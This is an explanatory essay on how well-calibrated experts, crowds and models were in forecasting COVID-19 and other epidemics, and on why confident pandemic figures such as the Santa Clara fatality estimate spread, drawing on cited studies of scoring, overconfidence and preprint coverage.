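Leral's account, published on the same day, mentions no response from the Congolese authorities. The sevenfold gap in the burial analysis applies to one city over part of one year, and other places may have recorded a larger or smaller share of their deaths. The analysis therefore does not support multiplying the national toll of 6,209 by seven, which would give more than 43,000 deaths.

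## Confidence compared with accuracy in pandemic forecasts

Researchers may never know how many people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had Ebola in May 2026, so they may never be able to check the estimate of 400 to 900 cases. Forecasts of reported cases and deaths are easier to check because anyone can compare them with the counts that agencies later publish. With enough comparisons, researchers can measure whether forecasters were as reliable as they believed.

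### Scoring ranges and probabilities

Coverage is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the outcome, so it should be about 90% for 90% ranges.

A forecaster can have good coverage without being accurate. Suppose a forecaster predicts a town's cases each week. Nine times out of ten she gives a range of 0 to 100,000, and the tenth time she gives a range of 7 to 8. About 90% of her ranges contain the outcome, but her forecasts are useless to the hospital. A colleague whose central estimates are usually within 5% of the outcome is much more accurate, but he is much worse calibrated because his ranges extend only 1% either side and most of them miss.

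A scoring rule combines accuracy and calibration in one number. The logarithmic score is a common choice for yes-or-no questions. One version is ln(2p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 0.69, and certainty in the wrong answer scores minus infinity.

Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right. Anna is 90% confident in each of her answers, and Ben is 70% confident in each of his.

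Anna: 7 × ln(1.8) + 3 × ln(0.2) = 4.11 − 4.83 = −0.71

Ben: 7 × ln(1.4) + 3 × ln(0.6) = 2.36 − 1.53 = 0.82

Anna was right as often as Ben, but she would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. Under the scoring rule, a forecaster maximises her expected score by stating the probability she believes.

The blogger Scott Alexander used a similar rule in *Mantic Monday* to score 20 predictions about the pandemic and its effects that he had published in April 2020. Two other people had answered the same questions. Alexander and one of them scored below zero, and the other finished barely above it after a late change to the rules. A few confident errors cancelled out many correct answers. All three were wrongly confident that the US presidential election would be called within a day (at least 80%) and that lockdown in the San Francisco Bay Area would end by November (about 90%).

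### Experts and the public in April 2020

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 other UK residents, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. They found the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Participants gave a best estimate for each of four quantities at the end of the year, then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

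| | Outcome | Expert median | Public median | Expert ranges containing it | Public ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain about three of the four outcomes. Experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, compared with 0.5 for the public. The average was only 0.7 for the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, so skill with numbers does not explain much of the difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that experts did better on the fatality questions because they had seen early estimates of the infection fatality rate. Members of the public may have been thinking of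 crude fatality rates like the 3.4% that WHO had announced a month earlier.

Only the first outcome in the table is a direct count. The two fatality rates come from an Imperial College analysis of October 2020, and the researchers calculated infections by dividing UK deaths by the UK rate. If the true UK rate was 9 per 1,000, there were 8.4 million infections. The experts' typical estimate of the rate would then look more accurate, and their estimate of infections less accurate. The survey also asked for a best estimate before the range, which tends to narrow the range, so participants may have seemed more overconfident than they were.

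### Pooled forecasts from US experts

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 15 to 22 infectious disease modellers in the United States each week from February to May 2020 and pooled their answers by averaging the probabilities they gave to each possible outcome. A pooled range is usually wider than one expert's range because it also reflects disagreement between experts.

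Five of the surveys, from 16 March to 4 May, asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The pooled central estimates ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, which compiled state figures, eventually reported 336,802 deaths. All five pooled ranges contained that number; the first four were 90% ranges and the last was an 80% range.

These ranges were very wide, with one starting at 6,000 deaths and another going up to 1.7 million, but they were still informative. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pool put the probability of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. Later that month, a computational model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

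The experts also predicted how many cases the country would have reported by the end of each week. All 13 pooled 90% ranges contained the outcome, although the central estimates in the first four surveys were 51% too low on average. McAndrew and Reich take the perfect coverage as a sign that the ranges may have been too wide, but the evidence is weak, because 13 perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would all contain the outcome about one time in four.

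Pooled 80% ranges from the same panel did less well. Recchia and colleagues cite a preliminary report on the survey of 16–17 March, which gave a range of 7,061 to 24,180 cases for 22 March, but the outcome was 33,404. The range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, and the outcome was 139,061. Unless the pooling method changed between the two reports, the outcome for 22 March must have fallen between the upper ends of the 80% and 90% ranges. Testing a forecaster at only one confidence level can therefore miss a problem at another.

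The pool may have done worst at estimating total US infections, which nobody could count. Its estimate in early March was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than most estimates modellers made a year later, though the gap was much smaller by late April. The later estimates also come from models, so this compares the pool with other estimates, not with a known outcome.

### Crowds and statistical models

By summer 2021 forecasters had more than a year of data on COVID-19, but many of their ranges were still too narrow. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a public forecasting contest that ran for 13 weeks from May to August 2021. Ninety people took part, including 21 self-described experts, but most submitted only one forecast. The researchers combined the forecasts each week and compared the result with the European Forecast Hub's ensemble,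 which combines predictions mainly from computational models. The table gives the coverage of forecasts for two weeks ahead.

| | 50% ranges | 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, whole crowd | 38% | 69% |
| Cases, experts only | 46% | 77% |
| Cases, non-experts only | 31% | 54% |
| Cases, Forecast Hub | 38% | 69% |
| Deaths, whole crowd | 54% | 77% |
| Deaths, Forecast Hub | 77% | 100% |

The crowd and the Forecast Hub were equally overconfident about cases. For deaths, the Forecast Hub's ranges were, if anything, too wide. Bosse and colleagues scored the crowd's case forecasts 5% worse overall than the Forecast Hub's when they measured errors in numbers of cases, but 9% better when they measured errors proportionally, which gives more weight to weeks with few cases.

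Picard and Osthus (2022), in *Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models*, examined 20 models that predicted total COVID-19 deaths in each US state one week ahead. Each model made roughly 2,000 forecasts between June 2020 and March 2021. For each model, they divided the share of outcomes that fell outside its ranges by the share that should have. For example, if a model's 95% ranges contain 85% of outcomes, they miss 15% instead of 5%, and the ratio is 3. Ratios between 3 and 10 were typical, and many were above 10, the ratio at which a 95% range misses half the time.

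Models with narrow forecast ranges were no more accurate than models with wide ones, so readers did not get a more accurate forecast by trusting the most confident model.

Picard and Osthus mainly blame the way researchers build models. Researchers try a model, check its fit, adjust it and try again, then calculate the range as if they had chosen the final version before seeing any data. Those who simulate the spread of infection also tend to understate the uncertainty in their inputs and struggle to anticipate changes in people's behaviour or in the virus. Picard and Osthus propose widening each new range according to how badly recent ones missed. This needs frequent results and errors that do not change too quickly, so it would help little in the first weeks of an epidemic.

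### When many forecasters miss together

In the UK survey, 39 of 108 experts gave a range that contained the number of deaths. Because all the experts were predicting the same number, this is closer to one test of expert judgement than to 108.

Suppose a thousand people know that a wheel numbered from 1 to 100 is fair, and each gives 1 to 75 as a 75% range for the next spin. All of them are perfectly calibrated. But one time in four the wheel stops above 75 and all thousand ranges miss, so a researcher who saw only that spin would report 0% coverage.

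Real forecasters give different ranges, but they read the same reports and the same events surprise them. If r is the correlation between one forecaster's success and another's, then n forecasters answering one question provide about as much information as this number of independent tests:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 108 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two.

The four questions Recchia and colleagues asked provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because the researchers calculated one of the outcomes from two of the others. An unexpectedly large second wave in the autumn could have made most experts wrong about both deaths and infections. This problem also partly affects the comparison with the public. If 20,000 people had died, the public's median forecast for deaths would have been exactly right and the experts' median 50% too high. The experts'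 advantage on fatality rates is more convincing, because those rates depended less on what happened after April.

The objection applies to good results too. The five pooled US ranges for deaths in 2020 all contained the actual number, but they were all predicting that same number, so they amount to little more than one success. In the UK contest, the crowd's 90% ranges for cases missed four times out of 13. If the weeks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss that often only about 3% of the time. But every method overshot when cases peaked on 17 July, and the predictions stayed far too high for the next three weeks, so this one turning point may explain most of the misses.

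Meeting this objection requires many outcomes that do not depend on the same surprise, and the state death forecasts come much closer to providing them. Suppose each week's forecasts for all 50 states count as a single test. Over 40 weeks, a calibrated model's 95% ranges would miss about twice. A model with a ratio of 3 would miss six times, and a calibrated model would miss at least that often by chance in only about one in 70 such periods. This exaggerates the strength of the evidence because weeks in the same wave are not fully independent, but many of the models had ratios well above 3.

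Overconfidence also appears in forecasts of other epidemics and in other fields. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual death toll. Four of the seven "best case" forecasts were too high. COVID-19 forecasts were mostly too low, so a consistent bias towards optimism or alarm cannot explain both results. Recchia and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 studies, mostly of professionals making judgements in their own fields. Participants gave about 5,000 ranges that were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In every study, the ranges contained it less often than that on average.

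A single miss can also be strong evidence of overconfidence if the forecaster gave the outcome almost no chance. The US modellers surveyed on 16–17 March gave the smallest, most likely and largest number of cases they thought possible for 29 March. The count for that date was higher than the upper limits that 15 of the 18 gave. If they meant "largest possible" literally, such a miss should be very rare, even if their errors were correlated. They may not have meant it literally, though, and McAndrew and Reich later asked for percentiles instead because these were clearer.

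### When poor calibration shows poor reasoning

A person can reason well and still be badly calibrated. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, gives the example of a student whose teacher handed her an outdated geography textbook. She will be wrong more often than she expects, but she is misinformed, not irrational. Dorst uses "overconfident" to mean more confident than the evidence justifies, and he argues that a gap between confidence and accuracy does not always show overconfidence.

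According to Dorst, a gap between a person's confidence and accuracy is good evidence of irrationality when two conditions hold. He calls the first Deference: an observer who learned how confident the person ought to be would adopt the same confidence. This fails when the observer knows something the person does not, such as that the textbook is out of date. He calls the second Independence: an observer who knows how confident the person ought to be, and then learns that some answers were right, would not change their confidence in the rest.

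Correlated errors violate Independence. Dorst imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, a perfectly rational person is 60% confident in heads for every toss. But the coin will land heads either ten times or never, so that person is certain to be badly calibrated on this test.

Even a judge with the right level of confidence can look overconfident when a test turns out to be unexpectedly hard. Dorst simulated an ideal judge whose confidence was always exactly right. On the tests where she happened to get only 60% of answers right, her average confidence was 72.7%, because some of her reasonable guesses had been unlucky. Dorst also had about 200 Americans judge which of two US cities was larger. On questions that fewer than 75% of them answered correctly, their average confidence was 75% and they were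 right 45% of the time. On the easier questions they were underconfident, since their average confidence was 85% and they were right 92% of the time. An ideal judge would have shown only part of this pattern.

Dorst developed the argument for questions with two possible answers and suggests that it extends to ranges. An earlier draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020), includes overly narrow ranges among the errors to expect from rational people. This could apply to COVID-19. Researchers are especially interested in forecasts from spring 2020 because the pandemic turned out so badly. If it had faded by May, those forecasts would have attracted less attention, and many would have looked too pessimistic.

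Forecasters can't use this defence indefinitely, because they learn from results. Someone whose 95% ranges have missed half the time for three months has good evidence that the ranges are too narrow, and it is unreasonable to keep publishing similar ones. The strongest test would therefore use many separate outcomes, chosen before anyone knew the answers, and forecasters who saw their own misses during the test. It would also estimate how often a careful forecaster would have missed, given how fast the epidemic was changing. The US state forecasts meet most of these conditions, since modellers could check their results every week for ten months. They are better evidence of unjustified confidence than any survey from spring 2020.

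Feedback can improve forecasts. The US expert panel began receiving its results on 9 March 2020, and its central estimates for weekly cases soon improved. Recchia and colleagues note that weather forecasters, who find out quickly whether they were right, are particularly well calibrated. Experts are often overconfident, but Recchia and colleagues also cite a study of more than 3,500 forecasts in which intelligence analysts were underconfident.

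Whether a forecaster was irrational matters less to someone using her forecast. Dorst agrees that calibration is a good guide to how wrong past judgements were. If a forecaster's ranges have often been too narrow, for whatever reason, her next one probably needs widening.

### Did amateur forecasters beat the epidemiologists?

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast public events. In April 2020 its users began answering the same questions as the US expert panel, and the site later compared the two groups on eight questions with clear answers. Four asked for probabilities, which the site graded with the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities. Lower scores are better, and the users averaged 0.30 while the experts averaged 0.66. On the other four, the users' central estimates were off by 11% on average and the experts' by 26%.

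Both leads are less secure than they look. Metaculus excluded a question about US cases on 26 April because the wording was ambiguous and some users had forecast the previous day's count. Excluding it was reasonable, but Metaculus users had scored 1.10 on the question and the experts 0.73. Including it would change their averages to 0.46 and 0.68 respectively.

Most of Metaculus's lead over the experts in central estimates came from one question, about new daily cases in Georgia. The experts estimated 1,044, and the outcome was 659, an error of 58%. On the other three questions, the average error was 13% for Metaculus and 15% for the experts, who were closer on two of the three.

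The Georgia forecast was also conditional. According to McAndrew and Reich, the experts expected 1,044 cases a day if the state loosened restrictions and 487 if it did not. Georgia had begun to reopen but then extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. McAndrew and Reich treat this as closer to the scenario without loosening, which gives an error of 18% on their data, compared with 75% under the loosening scenario. Someone else could reasonably disagree. When a forecast depends on a policy, people can dispute which policy was followed, and nobody can check the forecast for a policy that was not followed.

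The groups also forecast US deaths by the end of 2020. Recchia and colleagues report that in early May the experts' median was 256,000, with an 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. The Metaculus median was 197,000, with a range of 120,000 to 460,000. Both ranges contained the outcome. The experts' median was closer to it, but the Metaculus range was more useful because it was less than a third as wide.

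With so few questions, the ranking can change from week to week. A reader commenting on *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the experts had broadly outperformed Metaculus. The reader then added an update saying that, with more data, Metaculus users had again done better.

### Did LessWrong foresee the pandemic?

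LessWrong is an online community devoted to improving human reasoning, and some of its members have claimed that it recognised the danger of COVID-19 unusually early. In spring 2020 a member tested this claim in *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* by checking the dates of posts on the site. Six posts related to the virus had appeared by 20 February, the member's date for the start of the US stock market crash. They included notes on washing hands and a question about lasting disability among survivors. The number of posts rose sharply only around 27 February, about a week after that date and two days after the CDC warned Americans that disruption to daily life could be severe.

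Other members objected in the comments. Some pointed out that the market did not clearly fall until 24 February, that many members had been preparing privately, and that counting posts does not measure how good the information was. A hospital worker in Australia wrote that the site had been two or three days ahead of the hospital's managers. These are fair points, but outsiders cannot check private preparations. The community could also have been ahead of hospital managers and behind investors, so whether it was early depends on whom it is compared with.

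Defenders also cited a post from late January that gave a probability of more than 2% that the outbreak would kill over 50 million people within a year. The warning was early and unusually specific, and taking the risk seriously may have been right. But COVID-19 killed far fewer than 50 million people in its first year, so the post is not a prediction that came true. The forecast also cannot be scored, because "more than 2%" could mean 3% or 90%.

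This dated list gave 20 January for the first post, but a reader pointed out that it was from 28 January. The eight-day error matters because the dispute is over a lead of about a week.

People can also forget experts who warned early. *Experts shmexperts* (2020), a blog post, compares dated statements by Imperial College with those of commentators such as the economist Robin Hanson. By 25 January, Imperial had estimated that each infected person would infect 2.6 others. Hanson correctly concluded in the first half of February that the virus would spread widely. These dates do not support the story that outsiders noticed the danger while experts ignored it, although anyone who compiles such a timeline chooses which experts and commentators to include.

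Judging the danger well in February does not guarantee judging it well later. *How we failed*, a self-critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes that community as slow to change its behaviour when better estimates of the fatality rate arrived. Its author had the impression that members were also slow to return to fairly safe outdoor activities, even after vaccination.

Selective memory can make a lucky forecaster look skilled. If 100 commentators each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. People will probably remember that commentator and forget the other 99. Vague predictions can also make a forecaster's record look better than it is. Someone who warns that every outbreak could become a disaster will eventually be right, and if the warnings had no date, threshold or probability,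 nobody can count the earlier ones as misses.

Alexander avoided most of these problems by publishing his probabilities in advance and marking all of them, but *Mantic Monday* shows that the marking still required some judgement. One question was whether New York would still be "widely considered" the worst-hit US city at the end of 2020. Alexander was inclined to mark it false but changed his mind after another contestant polled people, who said it was true.

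## How confident claims about pandemic figures spread

Few people who hear a pandemic figure know how often its source has been right. Most find it in a news story or a post, without the underlying data, and have to judge it by how it sounds. Overstated claims do well in these conditions for four plausible reasons. Listeners may take confidence as a sign of knowledge, extreme estimates may attract more attention, people may drop caveats when they retell a finding, and they may favour figures that support the policies they prefer. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

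### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of assuming that a more confident speaker knows more. Price et al. (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

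Trusting confident people is often sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, gave pairs of students a shared task, such as deciding which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One partner had strong evidence and the other weak, and both earned most if they agreed on the right answer. Partners with strong evidence felt more confident and persuaded the other person on 86% of trials, compared with 8% for those with weak evidence. On a harder task with faces, the figures were 61% and 32%.

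Nobody in those pairs gained by exaggerating. Pulford and colleagues contrast them with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car is good for five more years. A commentator who wants viewers, or a politician who wants support for a policy, has more reason to exaggerate than the helpful partner but less than the dealer, and the audience may not know how much.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) studied what happens when listeners can find out that a speaker was wrong. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, saw an adviser's guess and could then revise their own. The fictional advisers were about 95% or about 30% confident on average, and were either always right or always wrong. When participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest credibility ratings.

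A second study varied how easily its 377 participants could check the adviser. The table shows how far participants moved, on average, from their own guess towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a small payment | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

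Without feedback, confidence made advice much more persuasive, and accuracy made no difference because participants could not see it. With free feedback, the difference between confident and unconfident advice was small enough to be due to chance. When participants had to pay for feedback, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

Claims about the infection fatality rate (IFR) in early 2020 most resembled the experiment's no-feedback condition, since nobody could check them for weeks or months. But the experiment's participants were mostly students guessing strangers' weights, and each had only one adviser. In a public dispute, critics point out errors for free, and listeners may already favour one answer.

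Speakers can also be wrong without losing credibility. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2018), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that people who had expressed overconfidence in words looked worse than cautious people once their actual performance was revealed. People who had shown it only through their manner still looked better than cautious people, unless their confidence was clearly tied to a claim that others could check. On this evidence, a commentator who says they are certain that deaths will stay below 10,000 risks much more credibility than one who merely sounds certain that officials are exaggerating.

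In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) report that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which covers 11 studies and 4,806 participants, found that people preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving ranges or probabilities. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that, if anything, adding a confidence interval usually made advice slightly more persuasive. An expert can therefore say confidently that a fatality rate is between 0.3% and 1%, and benefit from that confidence without claiming to know the exact number.

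### How extreme estimates get selected

The most repeated figure can be badly wrong even if every researcher is unbiased and nobody cares how confident they sound. Suppose 20 teams estimate an IFR whose true value is 1%. Each team is right on average, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The average of their estimates will be close to 1%. But the highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is typically 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so

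expected highest estimate = 1% + 1.87 × 0.3% = 1.56%

The lowest estimate will be about 0.44%. If newspapers that support lockdowns quote the highest estimate and newspapers that oppose them quote the lowest, their readers will believe fatality rates that differ by a factor of 3.5. With 100 teams, the expected extremes are 1.75% and 0.25%, so more research widens the gap between readers who hear only about the extremes.

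Selecting the highest estimate also favours careless work. If ten of the 20 teams have a standard error of 0.15 percentage points and the other ten have one of 0.45, the highest estimate comes from the less precise group about 96% of the time and averages 1.7%.

Real attention is seldom so one-sided. Suppose instead that people share an estimate m times as often for each standard error by which it exceeds the truth. With many teams, the average figure that people see is then

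1% + ln(m) × 0.3%

This is 1.12% if m is 1.5 and 1.21% if m is 2. A mild preference for alarming numbers therefore causes only a mild overstatement, and one for reassuring numbers causes an equally mild understatement.

Attention to COVID-19 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, was extremely unequal. Zeng (2023), in *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*, examined 4,269 preprints from the first half of 2020 that had not been published in journals. The median preprint had 10 tweets and no news coverage, while the most tweeted had 20,799. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* ranked the Santa Clara study first, with 26,763 tweets and 434 news articles, and a paper claiming an "uncanny similarity" between parts of the new coronavirus and HIV fourth.

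This pattern is consistent with strong selection, but it doesn't prove that extreme results caused the attention. The second most tweeted preprint was about indoor transmission and the fifth was about tracking outbreaks through sewage, so preprints also got noticed for other reasons. A proper test would take every estimate of one quantity, such as the IFR, and check whether people shared estimates more often the further they were from the others.

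### Caveats lost between preprint and headline

A finding from a careful preprint can still reach the public as established fact. Three research groups checked how often news stories mentioned that a finding came from a preprint or was otherwise provisional.

The University of Washington (2021) summarises a study by Fleerackers and colleagues of how digital news outlets covered preprints early in the pandemic. More than 40% of the stories did not present the preprint as uncertain, and most of the others indicated uncertainty in only one way, usually by saying that the research had not been peer reviewed. More than 90% linked to a preprint, so readers could have looked for the caveats. The weight-guessing experiments suggest that many would not have done so, especially if the story was confidently worded.

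van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022), in *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found 114 mentions of preprints in four South African outlets. In 59% of cases, the article gave no sign that the finding was provisional, and often called the preprint simply "a study" or "a report". Another 24% used a label such as "preprint" without explaining it. Only 5% made the provisional status clear. They cite a Brazilian study in which about 28% of articles failed to mention it, so practice seems to have varied a lot between countries.

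Zeng looked at 468 English-language stories about preprints and found that 49% did not call the work a preprint, preliminary or unreviewed. Only 15% mentioned that it had not been through peer review. These labels were all missing from 24% of stories in medical and biology publications, compared with 57% in general news and 64% in business publications, the kinds of outlet where most people get their news.

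Each of these studies examined one step, from preprint to news story. Later retellings can remove more caveats. If three people retell a finding in turn and each keeps the caveat 60% of the time, only 22% of the final versions will still include it. Headlines removed the caveat from WHO's 3.4% figure in one step by dropping the word "reported".

A missing preprint label is also an imperfect measure of overclaiming. A journalist can omit the label but explain that the sample was small, or include it and still report a single number with no range. Peer review does not guarantee that uncertainty is reported, either. Ioannidis's review of fatality rates gave no uncertainty interval for its main result, even though it was published in a journal.

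There is some evidence that journalists were more careful than these figures suggest. Fiscutean and Rosu, in *Communicating scientific uncertainty during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used a dictionary of words that express uncertainty and found that both general and science-focused media used more of them at the start of the pandemic. Preprints may also have had less influence than their reputation implies. *Making science public*, a review of how journalists use freely available research, cites a study in which the five COVID-19 papers with the most media coverage had all passed peer review. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* reports an average attention score of 46 for COVID-19 preprints and 38 for journal articles, a small difference compared with the variation within each group.

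### Party and perceived risk

A high fatality rate seems to support closing schools and businesses, and a low one seems to support keeping them open. People who already have a view on closures may therefore easily accept a figure that fits it and look for faults in one that doesn't.

Beliefs about COVID-19 in the United States divided along party lines early in the pandemic. *The Relation between Media Consumption and Misinformation* cites polls from March 2020 in which Republicans were less worried than Democrats about exposure and less likely to see the outbreak as a major health threat. Its own telephone survey of 1,008 people, from 3 to 8 March, also found party differences in concern. In *Prevention is political*, a survey of 410 adults, participants' estimates of their own infection risk rose from the most strongly Republican to the most strongly Democratic. *A tale of two pandemics*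 found that party differences in behaviour and attitudes persisted.

These results are consistent with people judging figures by the policies they favour, but other explanations fit too. Democrats and Republicans follow different news outlets and trust different politicians. They also tend to live in different places, and the first large US outbreak was in New York City, where Democrats are a large majority. Someone there who expected to catch the virus in April 2020 may have been responding to the outbreak around them. A better test would show everyone the same fatality estimate, tell some people that it supported closures and others that it supported reopening, and compare how much each group believed it.

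Political sorting also did not affect every belief. In *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making*, a survey in which about a third of participants had already had a vaccine, Democrats and Republicans both estimated on average that 42% of other people had caught or would catch COVID-19. Republicans, contrary to their reputation, thought that a higher share of infections were severe (49%) than Democrats did (44%). Party may have influenced how worried people felt and what they wanted the government to do more than it influenced their estimates.

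### The reception of the Santa Clara study

The Santa Clara study had an extreme estimate, a clear political use and prominent scientists to promote it. In a March 2020 essay for the health news site STAT, Ioannidis had complained about the lack of data and warned that long lockdowns could be premature. Bendavid and Bhattacharya had questioned quarantines in the *Wall Street Journal*. When their preprint appeared on 17 April with an infection fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%, readers already knew which policy the result would support.

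Undark's *On Covid-19, a Respected Science Watchdog Raises Eyebrows* describes how, over the following week, critics attacked the way the team had recruited volunteers and said false positives might explain the result. Undark added that, at an IFR of 0.12%, New York City's deaths would have required more infections than the city had residents. BuzzFeed News reported that Bhattacharya's wife had emailed families at a school to recruit participants, telling them the test could show whether they could "return to work without fear". That message could have attracted people who suspected they had already been infected.

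Meanwhile, Ioannidis appeared on several Fox News programmes. He told the host Mark Levin that the best available data put the risk of death for an infected person "probably in the range of one in a thousand". That is 0.1%, slightly below the lowest figure in the preprint. The preprint had acknowledged that its sample might be unrepresentative, but on television his only caveat was the word "probably". He also compared most people's risk of dying from the virus to that of driving to work and back. Prabhat Jha, an epidemiologist at the University of Toronto, told Undark that this claim "might well be true" but that the team's data were not good enough to support it.

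Some critics claimed more than their evidence supported. Alexander Rubinsteyn, a geneticist, told Undark that "pretty much no one with statistical acumen" believed the Santa Clara study or a related one in Los Angeles. Yet Undark noted similar results from Germany and the Netherlands, and Gelman, one of the study's best-known critics, said he was not claiming that the team was wrong. Rubinsteyn also suggested that Ioannidis was too attached to being an iconoclast. Others found it suspicious that scientists who had already called the threat overblown ran a study likely to make it look small. Their earlier opinions were a good reason to check the work closely, but were not evidence that its faults were deliberate.

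The public argument also simplified what Ioannidis had said. In Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* (2020), Shannon Brownlee and Jeanne Lenzer recall that his STAT essay had allowed for anything from 10,000 US deaths to a toll like that of the 1918 flu. Critics seized on the low figure. Some accused him of wanting the country to do nothing, although he told Levin that acting "decisively and urgently" had been right.

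Brownlee and Lenzer also defended Ioannidis against the suggestion that money had influenced the study. David Neeleman, who founded the airline JetBlue, had given $5,000 to a Stanford fund that supported it. Ioannidis told them he had received nothing, and an outside law firm working for Stanford found no evidence that funders had influenced the study's design, execution or reporting. This reasonably answers the claim that the donation affected the result, though BuzzFeed maintained that the authors knew about the donation and that one had thanked Neeleman for it.

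But the essay rejected every charge, including the scientific one, and dismissed as absurd the argument that all 50 positive tests could have been false. BuzzFeed replied that critics had said only that the data could not rule this out. The reanalyses of the first version showed that the critics were right about that. The magazine later added a long list of corrections, one of which replaced "false negatives" with "false positives" in the passage that called the critics' statistics absurd. The magazine had not labelled the essay as opinion or disclosed that Brownlee and Lenzer had previously worked with Ioannidis. The essay had also left out the concerns about recruitment, a whistleblower's complaint and the Stanford scientists who said they could not verify the test's accuracy.

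The critics therefore had the better case on the statistics, though the defenders had a fair case against some of the accusations about motive. Neither Ioannidis's motives nor his critics' manners were evidence of how many people in Santa Clara County had antibodies. The dispute also makes the count of 26,763 tweets harder to interpret, because it includes tweets from people who shared the preprint to attack it as well as from those who believed it.

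### Do confident claims spread further?

To learn whether confident claims about pandemic figures spread more than cautious ones, researchers need to compare many claims of both kinds, including those that failed to spread. Famous cases are not enough, because people remember the confident claims that spread and forget the ones that nobody shared.

Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, compared 2.16 million tweets about scientific findings. A language model scored the uncertainty of each tweet's wording from 1 to 7. Among tweets by the same user, those one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets after adjusting for features such as length and emotional language, and 2% fewer without those adjustments. Users whose tweets were more uncertain on average also got about 10%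 fewer retweets per standard deviation, but such users may differ in many other ways.

These effects are small. Even across the full range of scores, from about 2 to 5.5, the same pattern would mean only about 30% fewer retweets. By comparison, the Santa Clara preprint had more than 2,000 times as many tweets as the median preprint in Zeng's sample. Confident wording might give a claim a slight advantage, but it cannot explain differences of that size.

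Stavrova and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether the wording itself caused the difference. They used ChatGPT to write a confident and an uncertain version of ten messages, and showed 292 people one version of each. In one pair, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids in the confident version, and "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so in the uncertain one. People trusted the uncertain versions less and were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share them.

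The language model gave the confident versions an average uncertainty score of 3.32, almost the same as the real tweets' average of 3.33. The uncertain versions averaged 5.19, close to the highest score among the real tweets. By that measure, the experiment compared ordinary wording with extremely hedged wording. It is good evidence that piling up words like "might" and "potentially" puts people off sharing, but weaker evidence that exaggeration makes a finding spread further than a plain statement would. The experiment also measured only what people said they would share, and it did not test numerical ranges.

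Other features of a message may matter as much as its confidence. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each additional positive emotional word in a tweet about a COVID-19 paper was associated with 7.5% more retweets, with a stronger effect for preprints. This result may not apply to science in general, because Stavrova and colleagues found slightly fewer retweets for positive language in their broader sample. *Identifying features of source and message that influence the retweeting* found that Chinese health agencies' posts on the social network Weibo got more reposts when they were about severity, reassurance or practical action, but not when they emphasised uncertainty. The Santa Clara result reassured many people, which could have helped it spread even if the team had described it more cautiously.

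### The costs of saying too little

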